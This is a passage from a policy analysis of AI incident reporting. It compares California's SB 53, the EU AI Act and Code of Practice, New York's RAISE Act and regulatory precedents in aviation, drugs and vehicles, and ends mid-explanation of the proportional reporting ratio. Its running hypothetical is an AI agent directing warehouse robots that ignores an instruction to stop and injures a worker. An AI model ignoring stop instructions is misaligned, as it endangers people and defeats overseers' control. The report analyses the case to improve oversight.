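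Dixon and Frase also compare figures for cars with driver assistance or automated driving. The US road safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. This comparison is weaker than the one from hospitals, because the agency does not investigate every crash it hears about and such cars were becoming more common. The order still plausibly brought in many crashes that the agency would otherwise have missed.

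Reports from the public can fill some of the gaps in a mandatory list by revealing problems that nobody foresaw. Car owners, for example, can report defects on the road safety agency's website, and the agency uses their reports to open investigations and start recalls.

Public reporting alone also leaves gaps. Dixon and Frase found only two databases that tried to collect AI harms of every kind, and both depended on people submitting media coverage. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023. A warehouse injury that no journalist covered would probably not appear in either. The databases also classified harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine them.

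Dixon and Frase want one government body to set a minimum list of questions, which other agencies could adapt to their own fields. They criticise NAIAC for suggesting that existing regulators receive the reports, because an incident with a general-purpose model may not fall under any of them. In their sequel, *AI Incidents* (2025), they set out what mandatory reports should contain and recommend that voluntary and public reports draw on the same list.

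A shared list would help an authority match reports of the same accident. The developer, the warehouse company and the worker might each report the accident, and an authority that failed to match their reports would count three. If it matched them, it would have the model's logs, the instruction to stop and a description of the injury in one file. The proposal is convincing on this point, but somebody has to do the matching, and public reports are likely to be the hardest to match because they will often lack the name of the model.

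### How long a developer has

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or a public safety agency rather than Cal OES.

The EU AI Act has no fixed number of days for frontier models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers to report "without undue delay". The numbers come from the Code of Practice, whose signatories must send a first report within these limits, except in exceptional circumstances:

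- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A power cut has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because a disruption or cyberattack may still be spreading, and the authorities can limit the damage if they hear about it quickly. It can also take longer to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

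From January, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, also had a 72-hour limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts that limit with the 15 days in SB 53, the later law.

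Cybersecurity rules often set even shorter deadlines. Dixon and Frase list limits of 36 hours for US banks and one hour for civilian federal agencies. The agencies can meet this deadline because the government moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process, so a first report only has to describe what has happened.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline set in days needs a clear starting point. Suppose the warehouse accident happens on day 0. On day 20, a routine scan of the developer's logs flags a session in which the agent kept working after an instruction to stop. The developer asks the warehouse company about it and learns of the injury the same day. It takes the developer's engineers until day 32 to rule out a fault in the warehouse company's software and trace the behaviour to the model.

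The table gives the deadline for each starting date. The warehouse accident would fall under the two 15-day limits and New York's 72-hour limit. The other rows show how the same dates would affect other kinds of event.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if the clock starts on day 20 | Deadline if it starts on day 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Day 21 | Day 33 |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | Day 22 | Day 34 |
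| New York | 72 hours | Day 23 | Day 35 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Day 25 | Day 37 |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Day 30 | Day 42 |
| EU Code, serious harm to health | 15 days | Day 35 | Day 47 |
| SB 53, all other cases | 15 days | Day 35 | Day 47 |

The California Legislature did not define "discovering". The developer could argue that it discovered the incident on day 32, when its engineers could first rule out an ordinary software fault, because the law covers a loss of control that causes injury. The state's Attorney General could answer that on day 20 the developer knew about both the ignored instruction and the injury. The developer's argument fits the wording better, but it would let a company delay its report by investigating slowly. The difference here is only 12 days, but it could be months if the company gave the investigation to one busy engineer.

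The EU Code has a similar problem. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger the duty to report, but the deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the involvement. On a literal reading, a company that suspects involvement on day 20 and becomes aware of it on day 32 has a duty to report from day 20, but the deadline only starts running on day 32. The more sensible reading is that the deadline also runs from a reasonable suspicion, since the lower standard of proof would otherwise do little to speed up reports.

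When someone dies, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than 10 days after it becomes aware of the serious incident. Because the 10-day limit runs from when the provider learns of the incident, a slow search for the cause is less of an excuse for reporting late. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

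*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the law's text, under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Hochul's earlier memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. Without the reasonable belief test, a company could put off the deadline by never making a formal decision.

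In the warehouse case, the time limit for reporting would probably start on day 20 under this test if the log showed that the model acknowledged the instruction and carried on. If the log showed only that the robots kept moving, the developer might not have a reasonable belief until its engineers had ruled out some other causes, sometime before day 32.

The first 20 days don't count under any of these rules. A developer might have found the session on day 1 if it had scanned its logs every night, or might never have found it if it hadn't scanned them at all.

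### What the report must contain

California's SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. New York requires the same four. Cal OES could probably ask for more, since the statute requires these items but doesn't rule out others.

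The European Commission published a serious incident reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the template's fields follow the Code of Practice, which lists nine items. Seven belong in the first report, while a root cause analysis and any connected patterns the company has detected can come later.

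The OECD's common reporting framework is broader, because anyone can use it to report any AI incident or hazard. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible questions from four existing frameworks, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others. The seven mandatory fields cover the title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the person reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. A country that adopts the framework can make more fields mandatory.

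| Information | SB 53 | Commission's template | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Yes | Start and end dates | Optional |
| What happened | Short statement | Chain of events | Mandatory description |
| Harm and people affected | No separate item | Yes | Type of harm mandatory, people affected optional |
| Model and version | No | The model involved | Optional |
| Safeguards | No | Failures and circumventions, in the later analysis | No separate field |
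| Logs and other evidence | No | A description of the available material | Mandatory supporting material |
| Cause | Only as far as needed to show that the incident qualifies | Root cause analysis, with inputs and outputs | System's relation to the incident mandatory, steps to reproduce it optional |
| Corrective action | No | Action taken or planned, and advice to the authorities | Optional |
| Internal use | Yes | No separate item | No separate field |

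An investigator of the warehouse accident would first need to know the exact version of the model. According to the Code's glossary, versions of one model can differ in their fine-tuning, safeguards and available tools. If a report gave only the model's brand name, the investigator might test a different version, one that obeys every instruction to stop. Under the glossary, "model" is read as the relevant version where the context requires it, so the Commission's request for "the model involved" should cover the version.

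The investigator would also need a list of the safeguards in place. The Commission comes closest to requesting this when it asks about safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. A company could answer that question accurately without mentioning a safeguard it had never installed or had switched off for this customer, although that might be the most important fact in the case.

Logs would show what the agent received and did. The Commission asks signatories to describe the material they have but does not require them to attach it. The OECD requires supporting material, though a link to a news article would be enough. According to act legal, the Commission wants companies to record information continuously because evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten before anyone notices an incident. In the example, the log from day 0 has to be kept for 20 days before anybody looks at it.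 Signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years.

Dixon and Frase suggest a more ambitious solution, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, in which an AI system would automatically save a snapshot of its technical state and surroundings when something goes wrong. They acknowledge that companies would worry about security and trade secrets. The recorder would also need a rule for recognising a failure, which is easy after a crash but hard when a chatbot gives a plausible answer about bromide.

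The causal account takes longer to complete than the other fields. The Commission first asks for the chain of events, and later for the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and the factors that contributed. Signatories can leave gaps in an early report if they note that the information is missing. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

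The corrective action field matters most to everyone who still uses the model. Without it, Cal OES could receive a report about the warehouse and not know whether the same version was still directing robots elsewhere. The Commission asks what the company has done, what it plans to do and what it recommends that the authorities do.

The EU's two-stage approach is better than California's short form, because a short first report works best when a fuller one has to follow, and SB 53 does not require one. The short form is still defensible, because a member of the public can complete it, a developer can send it before it understands the cause, and Cal OES can ask follow-up questions. Its question about internal use is also useful, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn of incidents arising from such use.

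Neither the four items in SB 53 nor the nine in the Code include the date the developer discovered the incident. If the warehouse report reached Cal OES on day 46, the office could not tell from the required items whether it was a day early or 11 days late. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a template for high-risk systems, has separate fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it and when the company realised it was reportable. It also has a field for whether a report is initial, a follow-up or final, which the template for general-purpose models apparently lacks. Companies could fill in these fields in a few minutes, and adding them to the other forms would make the deadlines much easier to enforce.

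### Penalties for failing to report

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident under SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) adds that only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers, such as the start-up with no revenue, must also report incidents but face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

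Even the maximum penalty of $1 million is modest. It is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million. SB 1047 would have set penalties for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

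The EU can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers begin.

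The Code is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines would not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act itself, for example by delaying unduly. A signatory that took 40 days to file a report due in 5 would struggle to defend itself, while a company that had never signed could argue about what "undue" means.

New York's final law has lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and injured people cannot sue under it.

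### Companies that do not look for incidents

The reporting section of SB 53 does not require developers to search for incidents, so even a high fine would have little effect on a company that never scans its logs. New York's reasonable belief test does not solve this, because a developer must still learn the relevant facts before it has to report.

California partly remedies this by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if they do not follow it. A company that promised in its framework to scan its logs and then stopped could therefore break the law even if it had not discovered an incident. But each company writes its own framework, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

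The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to review sources beyond their own logs, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A local news story about the warehouse could then lead the developer to check its records within days of the accident. The Code does not specify how often or how thoroughly signatories must search, so a company could still do the minimum.

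Outsiders have had little information to judge how well companies prepare. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI did tell the institute that it had response plans specific to AI safety, with thresholds for escalating a problem. The Chinese developer Z.ai described a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

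Employees are another check on a company that avoids looking for problems. Under SB 53, frontier developers cannot punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers must also give these employees clear notice of their rights, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York left whistleblower protections out of its final law. An engineer who saw that nobody was reading the warehouse logs could raise this before anyone had traced an injury to the model, whereas a member of the public would usually have nothing to report until after an accident.

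## What the authority does with a report

Suppose the developer in the warehouse example files its report with both Cal OES and the AI Office on day 35, just inside the 15-day limits. The model version that ignored the instruction to stop may still be directing robots in other warehouses. Whether anyone intervenes depends on what each office can do with the report, and California and the EU differ more on this than on the contents of their forms.

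### From receipt to correction

The authority first has to decide which reports are urgent, a step known as triage. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets no deadline for Cal OES to review developers' reports and no criteria for ranking them. The portal is on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so computer security staff may well be the first to read about the injured worker.

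Cal OES therefore has to work out its own method. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say the triage of incident information is one of the design choices that California should get right at the start. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, has since joined Cal OES.

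Cal OES could borrow a rule from other industries for ranking reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, found that national and international bodies in those industries concentrate on incidents that are severe, could escalate, point to greater risks or hold lessons for a whole industry. Local bodies are better placed to handle the rest. By this rule, the warehouse report should rank near the top, because one injury may reveal a fault in every copy of the model. It would rank near the bottom if Cal OES sorted reports by the number of people hurt.

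The authority then asks questions, since the "short and plain statement" may be only a few sentences long. SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand answers. The AI Office is better equipped because Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information from a model's developer. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers.

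In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws in California, New York and, more recently, Illinois require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. A Californian developer could presumably retrain the faulty model the day after reporting and keep no copy of the old one, unless another law or a lawsuit required one. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act addresses this problem by requiring providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could obscure the cause of an incident.

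Hoefer describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 in which NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what an agent did, look for the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The guidance covers training and evaluation, so it would not apply to an agent already working in a warehouse.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may use this power to check compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Its staff could run the version used in the warehouse and test whether it obeys an instruction to stop. They would still lack the warehouse company's software and records, because these powers apply to the model's developer. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting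 of 36 experts in December 2025, notes that confidentiality clauses typically keep developers and deployers from seeing each other's data. An investigator who can question only one of them may never learn whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it.

If the model is at fault, someone has to get it fixed. SB 53's reporting section does not let Cal OES order a developer to repair, restrict or switch off a model. In November, experts advising Governor Newsom proposed a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but it is not yet law. In the EU, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk,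 and one injury might not be enough. Withdrawal would achieve little if people had already downloaded the model's published weights.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification about a high-risk system. The Act sets no such deadline for the AI Office when it receives a report about a model.

The other warehouses also need a warning. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include other developers or deployers, and the reporting section has no procedure for alerting them. The developer could tell its own customers. If the fault might also affect rival models, the developer could share it under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, although the Future of Life Institute found it unclear exactly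 how companies use that agreement.

### Seven design choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim break a reporting system down into seven dimensions. The table applies them to the two duties on frontier developers.

| Dimension | Options | SB 53 | EU duty on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning, with fines for large developers that do not report | Both |
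| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers and the public report to Cal OES | Developers report to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety and some security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Mostly harm events | Mostly harm events |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public | Mandatory |
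| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing and an annual summary | Information requests, evaluation and regulatory action |

In this scheme, a hazard is a condition inside a system, such as a tendency to ignore instructions. It becomes a situation once the system operates in a setting where the condition matters.

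Wei and Heim then reviewed reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting, so the sample is more useful for learning how systems succeed than for estimating how often they fail. They did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they caution that some lessons may not apply outside the United States.

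Wei and Heim's main finding is that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. An authority that wants to learn from reports should make reporting painless, while one that wants to hold companies to account has to be able to penalise them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

They also found that regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the non-punitive ones. Reporters may trust an agency more when it cannot fine them. A regulator may even prefer not to receive reports if a long list of accidents would suggest it had done its job badly.

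An authority can learn more from several reporting channels than from one. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife estimated that 91 per cent reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also submitted. The network for pesticides is even wider and includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government departments. AI harms are probably at least as scattered, judging by the bromide case.

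### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The system that grew out of the TWA crash is the one that most proposals for voluntary AI reporting take as their model. Since 1975 it has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting. They attribute its success to these features:

- **An independent recipient.** The FAA regulates aviation but handed the running of the system to NASA, which has no power to punish an airline or a pilot.
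- **Confidentiality.** NASA removes identifying details from the reports.
- **Limited immunity.** The FAA cannot generally use a report as a basis for enforcement. Its rules exclude accidents and crimes from this protection.
- **Early involvement.** The FAA brought the industry into the design of the system from the start.

NASA also uses the reports to send out regular feedback about hazards, including some that no other source had revealed. This lets pilots see that the reports they file are used.

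The Federal Railroad Administration tried to repeat this with a confidential reporting system for close calls on the railways, which NASA also runs. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent recipient and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough without companies willing to take part.

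An independent recipient would be the easiest feature to copy for AI. NIST, for example, writes standards and cannot fine developers. The October guidance already creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA, so part of the structure exists.

Immunity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI, because it encourages pilots to report by protecting their licences. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or breaching a confidentiality agreement, so protection from retaliation would be more useful. Immunity for the company would be a much larger concession than immunity for a pilot, since it could protect a business that had saved money by neglecting safety.

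Confidentiality would also be weaker than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. An anonymous report about a cockpit could come from any of thousands of crews, so NASA could share a detailed account of a misunderstood clearance without exposing anyone. An AI agency would often have to remove the details that made a report useful, because a description of an unusual agent with unusual permissions might identify its developer to anyone in the field.

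Wei and Heim also have doubts, because AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and because harm from a general-purpose model can arise in any industry. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. The FAA also works very closely with airlines, and a similar relationship between an AI agency and a few powerful developers could give those developers too much influence over the agency.

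### The FDA's drug and device reports

The FDA requires manufacturers to report and lets doctors and patients report voluntarily. Wei and Heim give its MedWatch system as an example of a single system with different forms for different reporters. One analysis they cite estimates that device manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the database. The FDA would probably receive far fewer reports if manufacturers didn't have to submit them.

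The reports are useful mainly because the FDA can act on them. It can have a warning added to a drug's label while the cause is still uncertain, as it did with dronedarone, so that doctors can monitor their patients. A warning is much less drastic than a withdrawal, so an authority can justify it on weaker evidence.

If nine reports in ten come from manufacturers, the FDA depends heavily on the companies with the most to lose from a damaging report. Doctors and patients can correct an incomplete account only if they know they can file a report and take the trouble to do so. Wei and Heim also note that manufacturers of various products have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide known defects from the public.

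Different forms for different reporters would also work well for AI. A hospital could describe the illness and attach the patient's conversation, and the developer could supply the model version and logs. A hospital using Cal OES's single form would first have to argue that the illness was a critical safety incident.

An AI authority could issue provisional warnings too, and a developer can act faster than a drug company. It can change a hosted model's answers about bromide for every user at once, without waiting for doctors to read a new label. But a drug regulator already knows which products are on sale and what their labels say, while an AI authority would first have to find out which services run on the model, and might never be able to if the weights are published.

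### The crash order for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took a more direct approach in its 2021 order on crash reports, which placed the duty to report on the manufacturers and operators that held the data. A crash is also a good trigger for reporting because it is usually obvious that one has happened.

That advantage is also a limitation, because a duty to report crashes could easily miss a car that blocks an ambulance, which may do serious harm without touching anything. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. California has since passed a law that expands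 reporting by operators of these vehicles, and most of its requirements take effect in July 2028.

NHTSA has also dealt with companies that read their duties narrowly. An earlier rule required carmakers to hand over documents about safety defects but did not make clear which ones. According to a 2005 study that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers answered in confusing language and denied that problems were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the problems NHTSA had identified.

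The order is the best precedent for requiring both AI developers and operators to report. Under such a duty, the company running the robots in the warehouse example would have had to report the injury without waiting for the developer to scan its logs on day 20. The trigger works for robots and for agents that break into computers, since somebody usually notices a physical injury or a break-in. It would not work for a chatbot that gives harmful advice in ordinary conversation.

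NHTSA's letter is also a useful model for warning others. NHTSA described the pattern to the whole industry, asked developers to fix it and reminded them that the agency could take enforcement action. Cal OES could write a similar letter about agents that ignore instructions to stop, but it has no enforcement powers of its own like NHTSA's.

### Why candour and punishment conflict

If the developer's engineers had known for two months that the agent sometimes ignored instructions, and a manager had postponed the repair to meet a launch date, a candid report would include both facts, because they explain the accident and would help other companies avoid the same mistake. They are also the facts that a lawyer for the injured worker would most want. Hoefer points out that the more useful a report is for preventing the next incident, the more useful it is to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

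The company can respond to the threat of punishment by reporting as little as the law permits and by writing less down. Wei and Heim cite research on firms that keep fewer records for fear that opponents will use them in court. If this happens, the company itself lacks information it would otherwise have had. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of legal proceedings. Physicians might not have acted as they predicted, but their answers fit the experience of aviation.

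Aviation has gone furthest in separating learning from blame. Annex 13, an international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, requires near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. Companies and outside experts can take part in its investigations, and they have a reason to cooperate because they gain access to information about the accident.

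The Future Society warns that reporting requirements without enforcement speed up the documentation of incidents but don't prevent them. It also says that regulators rarely have both the expertise to understand what developers disclose and the authority to act on it. Cal OES, for example, could not order a repair even after several good reports of the same fault.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of consequences for companies protects people. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent where states closed this loophole. Companies may have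 improved their security to avoid explaining a breach to a prosecutor. The same pressure could make an AI developer more careful to prevent incidents, but also less candid about those that occur.

The conflict is easier to manage if legislators distinguish between penalties for failing to report an incident and penalties for the incident itself. A company has a reason to report if it expects a fine for concealment, but expecting a fine for whatever it reveals encourages it to conceal incidents. Few governments have even the first kind of penalty for AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report, two of them from the EU.

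California gave developers another reason for caution in November 2026, when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the state cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence. The reported allegation concerns safeguards, not the quality of any incident report. But the Attorney General can hold and pass on reports under SB 53 and is the only official who can sue for its penalties, so developers' lawyers will probably read every draft report with that in mind.

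### Remedies and their costs

Separate reporting channels are the remedy with the most support. Companies would have to report severe harm to a regulator, and could voluntarily report near misses and early warnings to an agency that does not punish. Gailmard and colleagues and The Future Society both recommend separating mandatory from voluntary reports. Voluntary reporting can itself be divided, as in aviation, where the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

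Splitting reports between two agencies would fragment the information. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and the results are hard to combine. An AI regulator might also never learn of ten near misses that preceded an injury, because the reports all went to the other agency. The two agencies could share patterns without naming companies, but there are so few frontier developers that the regulator might guess which one was involved.

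NAIAC's idea of a safe harbour has also found support. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection for firms that disclose near misses, or credit with the regulator for acting in good faith. Liability protection is much stronger because it could stop an injured person's lawsuit. With good-faith credit, that person could still sue, and the regulator might reduce a fine but could still impose one.

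Protecting reports of near misses takes little away from anyone because nobody was hurt, but protection is much harder to justify after an injury. If the warehouse developer could keep its report out of court, the worker might be unable to prove what the developer knew. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but leave the underlying logs and emails available to a court. The protection should lapse if the developer reported late, lied or had concealed the same fault before.

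That compromise also reduces the benefit. If the law protects only the report, a company that fears its emails could be used against it will still not be candid. The protection might at least let engineers speculate more freely about causes, and other developers often need that speculation before the facts are certain.

The easiest remedy is a rule that a report is not an admission of fault. Under the FDA's medical device rules, a report is already not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event. SB 53's reporting section has no such rule, but developers particularly need one because they must state why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A loss of control qualifies if it caused an injury or death, so the warehouse developer would have to state in writing that its model had injured someone, perhaps before its engineers were sure.

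California could fix this with one sentence allowing developers to report a suspected cause without conceding it. Plaintiffs could still rely on other facts in the report, so the change would reassure companies only a little and weaken injured people's claims only slightly.

### What the public and other governments learn

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. A journalist who asks Cal OES for the warehouse report will not get it, and neither will another company that runs a warehouse. The exemption does not mention court proceedings, so it may not prevent a plaintiff from seeking the report from the developer. This matters to companies because many of them fear lawsuits more than publicity.

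Some secrecy is justified, because a report might describe a way past a model's safeguards that still works, or expose how a developer protects its weights. When Cal OES or the Attorney General passes on a report, it must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. But some parts of a report need less secrecy than others. The name of the model and the fact that it ignored an instruction to stop would rarely help an attacker, and customers need both.

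From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters notes that the public will not learn which models were involved. Because Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public, a harm that only a member of the public noticed might never be included.

An annual summary will help legislators judge whether the definitions in SB 53 cover any actual incidents, but it will be of little use as a warning. In 1974, the TWA crash came only about six weeks after United's close call. A warehouse accident in January might first appear in a summary a year later, as one of several cases of loss of control, without the name of the model. If only two or three incidents qualified, Cal OES would have to choose between a summary too vague to learn from and one that let readers identify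 the company.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governments partly on whether they have published official records of how they received, handled or reported specific AI incidents since 2024. A table of annual totals would probably not meet that test. Cal OES could add short anonymous accounts of individual cases, as NASA does in *CALLBACK*, and publish urgent warnings without waiting for the annual summary.

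Governments face similar obstacles in sharing reports with each other. SB 53's list of recipients includes the federal government but no foreign authority, so Cal OES has no express permission to send the warehouse report to the AI Office. The list also includes "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether this covers agencies in other states. New York and Illinois have their own reporting duties, and California's list does not name their authorities.

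Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Each arrangement must be negotiated, and it is doubtful whether a state emergency office such as Cal OES would count as a foreign regulator. If the AI Office discovered that the warehouse model had injured workers in several countries, its easiest course might be to ask the developer to inform the other authorities.

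Governments already share reports of nuclear incidents through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors so that each report goes to people who operate similar equipment. An equivalent for AI could start with severe incidents involving models available in several countries. It would need a common form, an agreed way of naming model versions and a promise from each government about who may read the reports. Without that promise, a government would worry that a report about stolen weights or a dangerous capability could reach a rival state.

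## How reports become evidence about harm

A single good report can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had considered. An authority needs many reports to compare models, and it cannot work out how often a harm occurs from reports alone, however many it has. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that drug reports have this limit because they contain no information about people who took the drug and stayed well. Reports about a chatbot also leave out the people who used it without being harmed.

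Drug safety experts call information a "signal" when it suggests a new link between a product and a harm, and the link seems likely enough to be worth checking. A signal can come from one doctor's account of a patient or from a statistical pattern in thousands of reports. The statistical method is simple enough to apply to AI models, but existing AI incident data may have the same weaknesses as the method.

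### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how prominent a harm is among the reports on one product with how prominent it is among the reports on all the others. For self-harm and an invented model A, it needs four numbers:

- *a* is the number of reports on model A that concern self-harm;
- *b* is the number of reports on model A that concern anything else;
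- *c* is the number of reports on all other models that concern self-harm;
- *d* is the number of reports on all other models that concern anything else.

Imagine that an authority holds 7,000 reports, divided as follows.

| | Self-harm | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/1,000) / (60/6,000) = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4

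Self-harm makes up 4 per cent of reports on model A, four times its 1 per cent share of reports on other models.

When there are few reports, the ratio can be high by chance. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for drugs: the PRR must be at least 2, there must be at least three reports of the event, and chi-squared, a statistic that grows as chance becomes a less likely explanation, must be at least 4. In the example, chi-squared is about 53, so the result easily passes.

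Analysts also calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses this formula:

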